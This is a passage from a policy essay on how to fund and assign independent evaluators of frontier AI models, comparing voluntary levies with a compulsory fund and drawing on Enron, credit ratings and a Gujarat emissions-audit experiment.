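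Donations avoid this, and let METR refuse company money. But donors can lose interest or have stakes in AI companies, and donations do not grow in proportion to the number of models developers release. Government money suits tests that need secret information, such as those on AISI's cyber ranges, but it depends on ministers and legislators. The US government, for example, has proposed a sharp cut to the budget of NASA's verification programme.

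Under a pooled levy, AI companies pay for evaluations but someone else chooses the evaluator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose the assessors, with start-up money from the Frontier Model Forum.

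That may be enough. Suppose five companies each paid the lowest amount, $10 million a year. Using Brundage and colleagues' estimates, and assuming $5 million for an AAL-3 audit:

- income: 5 × $10 million = $50 million
- one AAL-3 audit per company: 5 × $5 million = $25 million
- four AAL-1 assessments per company at the top price: 20 × $0.6 million = $12 million
- left for retests, research and administration: $13 million

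This plan's weak point is that no company has to join or stay. The IVO paper makes the same criticism of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, so it cannot take that money back after an unwelcome ruling. But the board still depends on Meta to refill the trust.

### How a compulsory fund would work

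The IVO paper therefore proposes a fund backed by law. Companies would pay in advance, and the authorities could enforce payment of unpaid bills. One public or private body would decide which evaluators qualify as IVOs. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees, and a publicly accountable body would approve its budget. Neither the companies nor the IVOs would have a say in running it.

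For each assessment, each interested IVO would submit a plan that states the question, its methods and the access it needs. An allocation committee, whose members serve fixed terms, would first reject plans that are technically inadequate or insecure, then compare the prices of the rest. If several IVOs qualified, the committee could rotate the work among them. The company could object to the chosen IVO because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of skill, but could not name a replacement.

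The administrator would pay the IVO in stages, for example when it finished collecting data and when it delivered its report. The administrator would not need to see the findings. The IVO would get no extra money for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

The fund would have five accounts:

- assessments and monitoring
- a protected reserve for repeating tests, responding to incidents and checking whether a company has fixed a fault
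- shared methods, training and grants for new evaluators
- public reporting of combined findings
- administration, security and appeals

The reserve is the most valuable part of the design. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use, so a second team could repeat a suspicious test even if both objected. After the breaches of 2026, such a fund could have paid for an investigation without OpenAI's computing credits, but the investigators would still have needed a legal right to see OpenAI's records. The paper proposes that an arbitration authority with binding powers decide on such access. It would also let an IVO report "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, so that a company could not pass by withholding material.

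The IVO paper proposes basing the fund's fees partly on workload, including the number of model families and major changes. This is fair, but it gives a company a small financial reason to describe a major change as a minor one. Koivula and Tlaie suggest a levy on capital spending, which would cost a company the same however many tests the evaluators order.

The fund's main model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises American financial auditors and collects compulsory fees from public companies. Those fees pay for the supervision, but the companies still hire and pay their own auditors. The fees that drug companies pay towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews are a closer match, because the reviewers work for the regulator. A fund that assigned and paid private AI evaluators would therefore go further than financial auditing does today.

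### Evidence from Enron, credit ratings and Gujarat

The energy company Enron collapsed in the early 2000s after an accounting fraud. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and overlooked signs of the fraud. Koivula and Tlaie attribute this to fear of upsetting a valuable client. Banning audit fees that depend on the result would not have removed the pressure, because it came from the consulting work. American law has since barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. The IVO paper proposes a similar ban on IVOs selling advice or repairs to the developers they assess. California's general rule on financial relationships could support such a ban, but the agency would have to write one.

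Credit ratings show that government approval of evaluators is not enough when the companies being evaluated can choose among them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-designated agencies to rate their securities. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and many securities based on risky mortgages received top ratings. SB 813 has the same basic structure, in which the government designates evaluators and companies choose among them. The stakes are lower for now because California does not require anyone to obtain an assessment.

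Shopping for evaluators can distort results even if the developer publishes every report. Take the same 200 unsafe and 800 safe systems as in the earlier calculation on hidden results, and suppose that five approved evaluators miss 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the unsafe ones. As before, 760 of the safe systems pass:

- random assignment: the evaluators miss 30% on average, so about 7% of the passes are unsafe, as with a single agreed test
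- every developer picks the most lenient evaluator: 200 × 0.50 = 100 unsafe systems pass, so about 12% of the passes are unsafe

The figures are invented. They also don't show that the strict evaluators in the second case, who get no work, have to become more lenient or close.

The best evidence that a different payment system can change auditors' behaviour comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain industrial plants to have private auditors measure their emissions. The plants used to choose and pay these auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system that differed in four ways:

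- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but 59% exceeded it in repeat measurements. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The new system also led plants to reduce their emissions, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

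The experiment supports the pooled fund, because its random assignment and central payment are close to what the IVO paper proposes. But it tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. If the repeat measurements were essential, a fund that assigned and paid evaluators but rarely checked their work would achieve much less.

The IVO paper proposes releasing money for repeat tests when there are documented signs of risk, and having its oversight body review a random selection of past assessments. Gujarat also suggests repeating some tests at random. If an IVO did ten assessments a year and each had an independent one-in-five chance of being repeated by another team, the chance of at least one repeat would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. At AAL-1 prices, each repeat would cost up to $600,000. Repeating four of the 20 assessments in the earlier example would therefore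 cost up to $2.4 million, which the $13 million left over could cover.

Repeating an AI test is harder than measuring a chimney's emissions a second time. The developer must keep the tested version available, and two teams may get different results by chance, as AISI's ten-attempt cyber tests show. The second team would need enough runs to tell whether the first was careless or unlucky. Evaluators also disagree about what to measure, while Gujarat's auditors had a fixed limit and an agreed unit. An accuracy bonus would be hard to apply to a judgement such as whether a model is likely to sabotage its successor.

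### Cost, skills, politics and delay

Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. For a company at Illinois's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, a $600,000 assessment would cost 0.12% of that revenue, and a $5 million assessment would cost 1%. Cost is a stronger objection to extending the same rules to small companies or to every product built on a large model. The IVO paper proposes a sliding scale of fees and would reserve IVOs for systems that could cause severe or hard-to-reverse harm.

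The shortage of skilled evaluators is more serious. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, published by Fathom, which backed SB 813, quotes Shea Brown of the audit company BABL AI as saying that clients cannot tell which evaluators are competent. Strict conflict-of-interest rules make the shortage worse, since many people who understand these models have worked for the companies that build them. To assign evaluators at random, the fund would also need several qualified candidates for each job.

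The IVO paper proposes spending part of the fund on training and letting specialists work together under one responsible organisation. It also proposes proficiency tests, some hidden among an evaluator's ordinary cases, as in forensic laboratories. Hidden tests seem a better guide to competence than a certificate, because an evaluator who doesn't know which cases are tests has to take all of them seriously. But training takes years, and Illinois's first audits are due in 2028.

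The shortage of skills also affects test environments. Brown told Fathom that if a company has not built the infrastructure for repeatable tests of its agents, an outside auditor can do little more than probe for weaknesses or test individual parts. Rumman Chowdhury said she always works with the client to define what counts as good. An evaluator who does this helps set the passing standard for the company it is assessing. AB 1405's ban on auditing one's own earlier work might stop that evaluator from later certifying the same system in a covered audit. The fund's account for shared methods could pay for environments that belong to neither the evaluator nor the company.

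The risk of political capture is the strongest argument against giving a public body control of the money. A government that wanted fast releases could appoint sympathetic committee members, and one that disliked a particular company could send it the harshest evaluator. Fixed terms, published assignment rules and yearly outside audits of the fund would make this harder. Random assignment helps most, because it leaves no individual decision to influence. Separate accounts offer less protection than they seem to. California, for example, puts the fees it collects from registered auditors into a special fund, but the agency can spend them only after the legislature approves.

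Industry can also exert influence through the standards. SB 813 requires the agency's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know things the agency does not, and rival companies may monitor one another, but the companies also share an interest in tests they can all pass.

The remaining problem is delay. Leading companies release a model about every two months on average, according to the IVO paper, and an evaluation of 20 business days would take nearly half that time. If the fund also had to invite and compare bids before each release, the evaluation might not start until after the launch. The fund could avoid this by assigning an IVO to each developer for a fixed period, perhaps two years, and then assigning a different one. The IVO would already have its contract, access and test environments when a new model was ready.

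Brundage and colleagues also propose spreading the work out, with periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's decision-making, and extra checks when the company releases a model or has an incident. Illinois's yearly audit does not delay releases, but a dangerous model could be on the market for months before an auditor looked at how the company had tested it.
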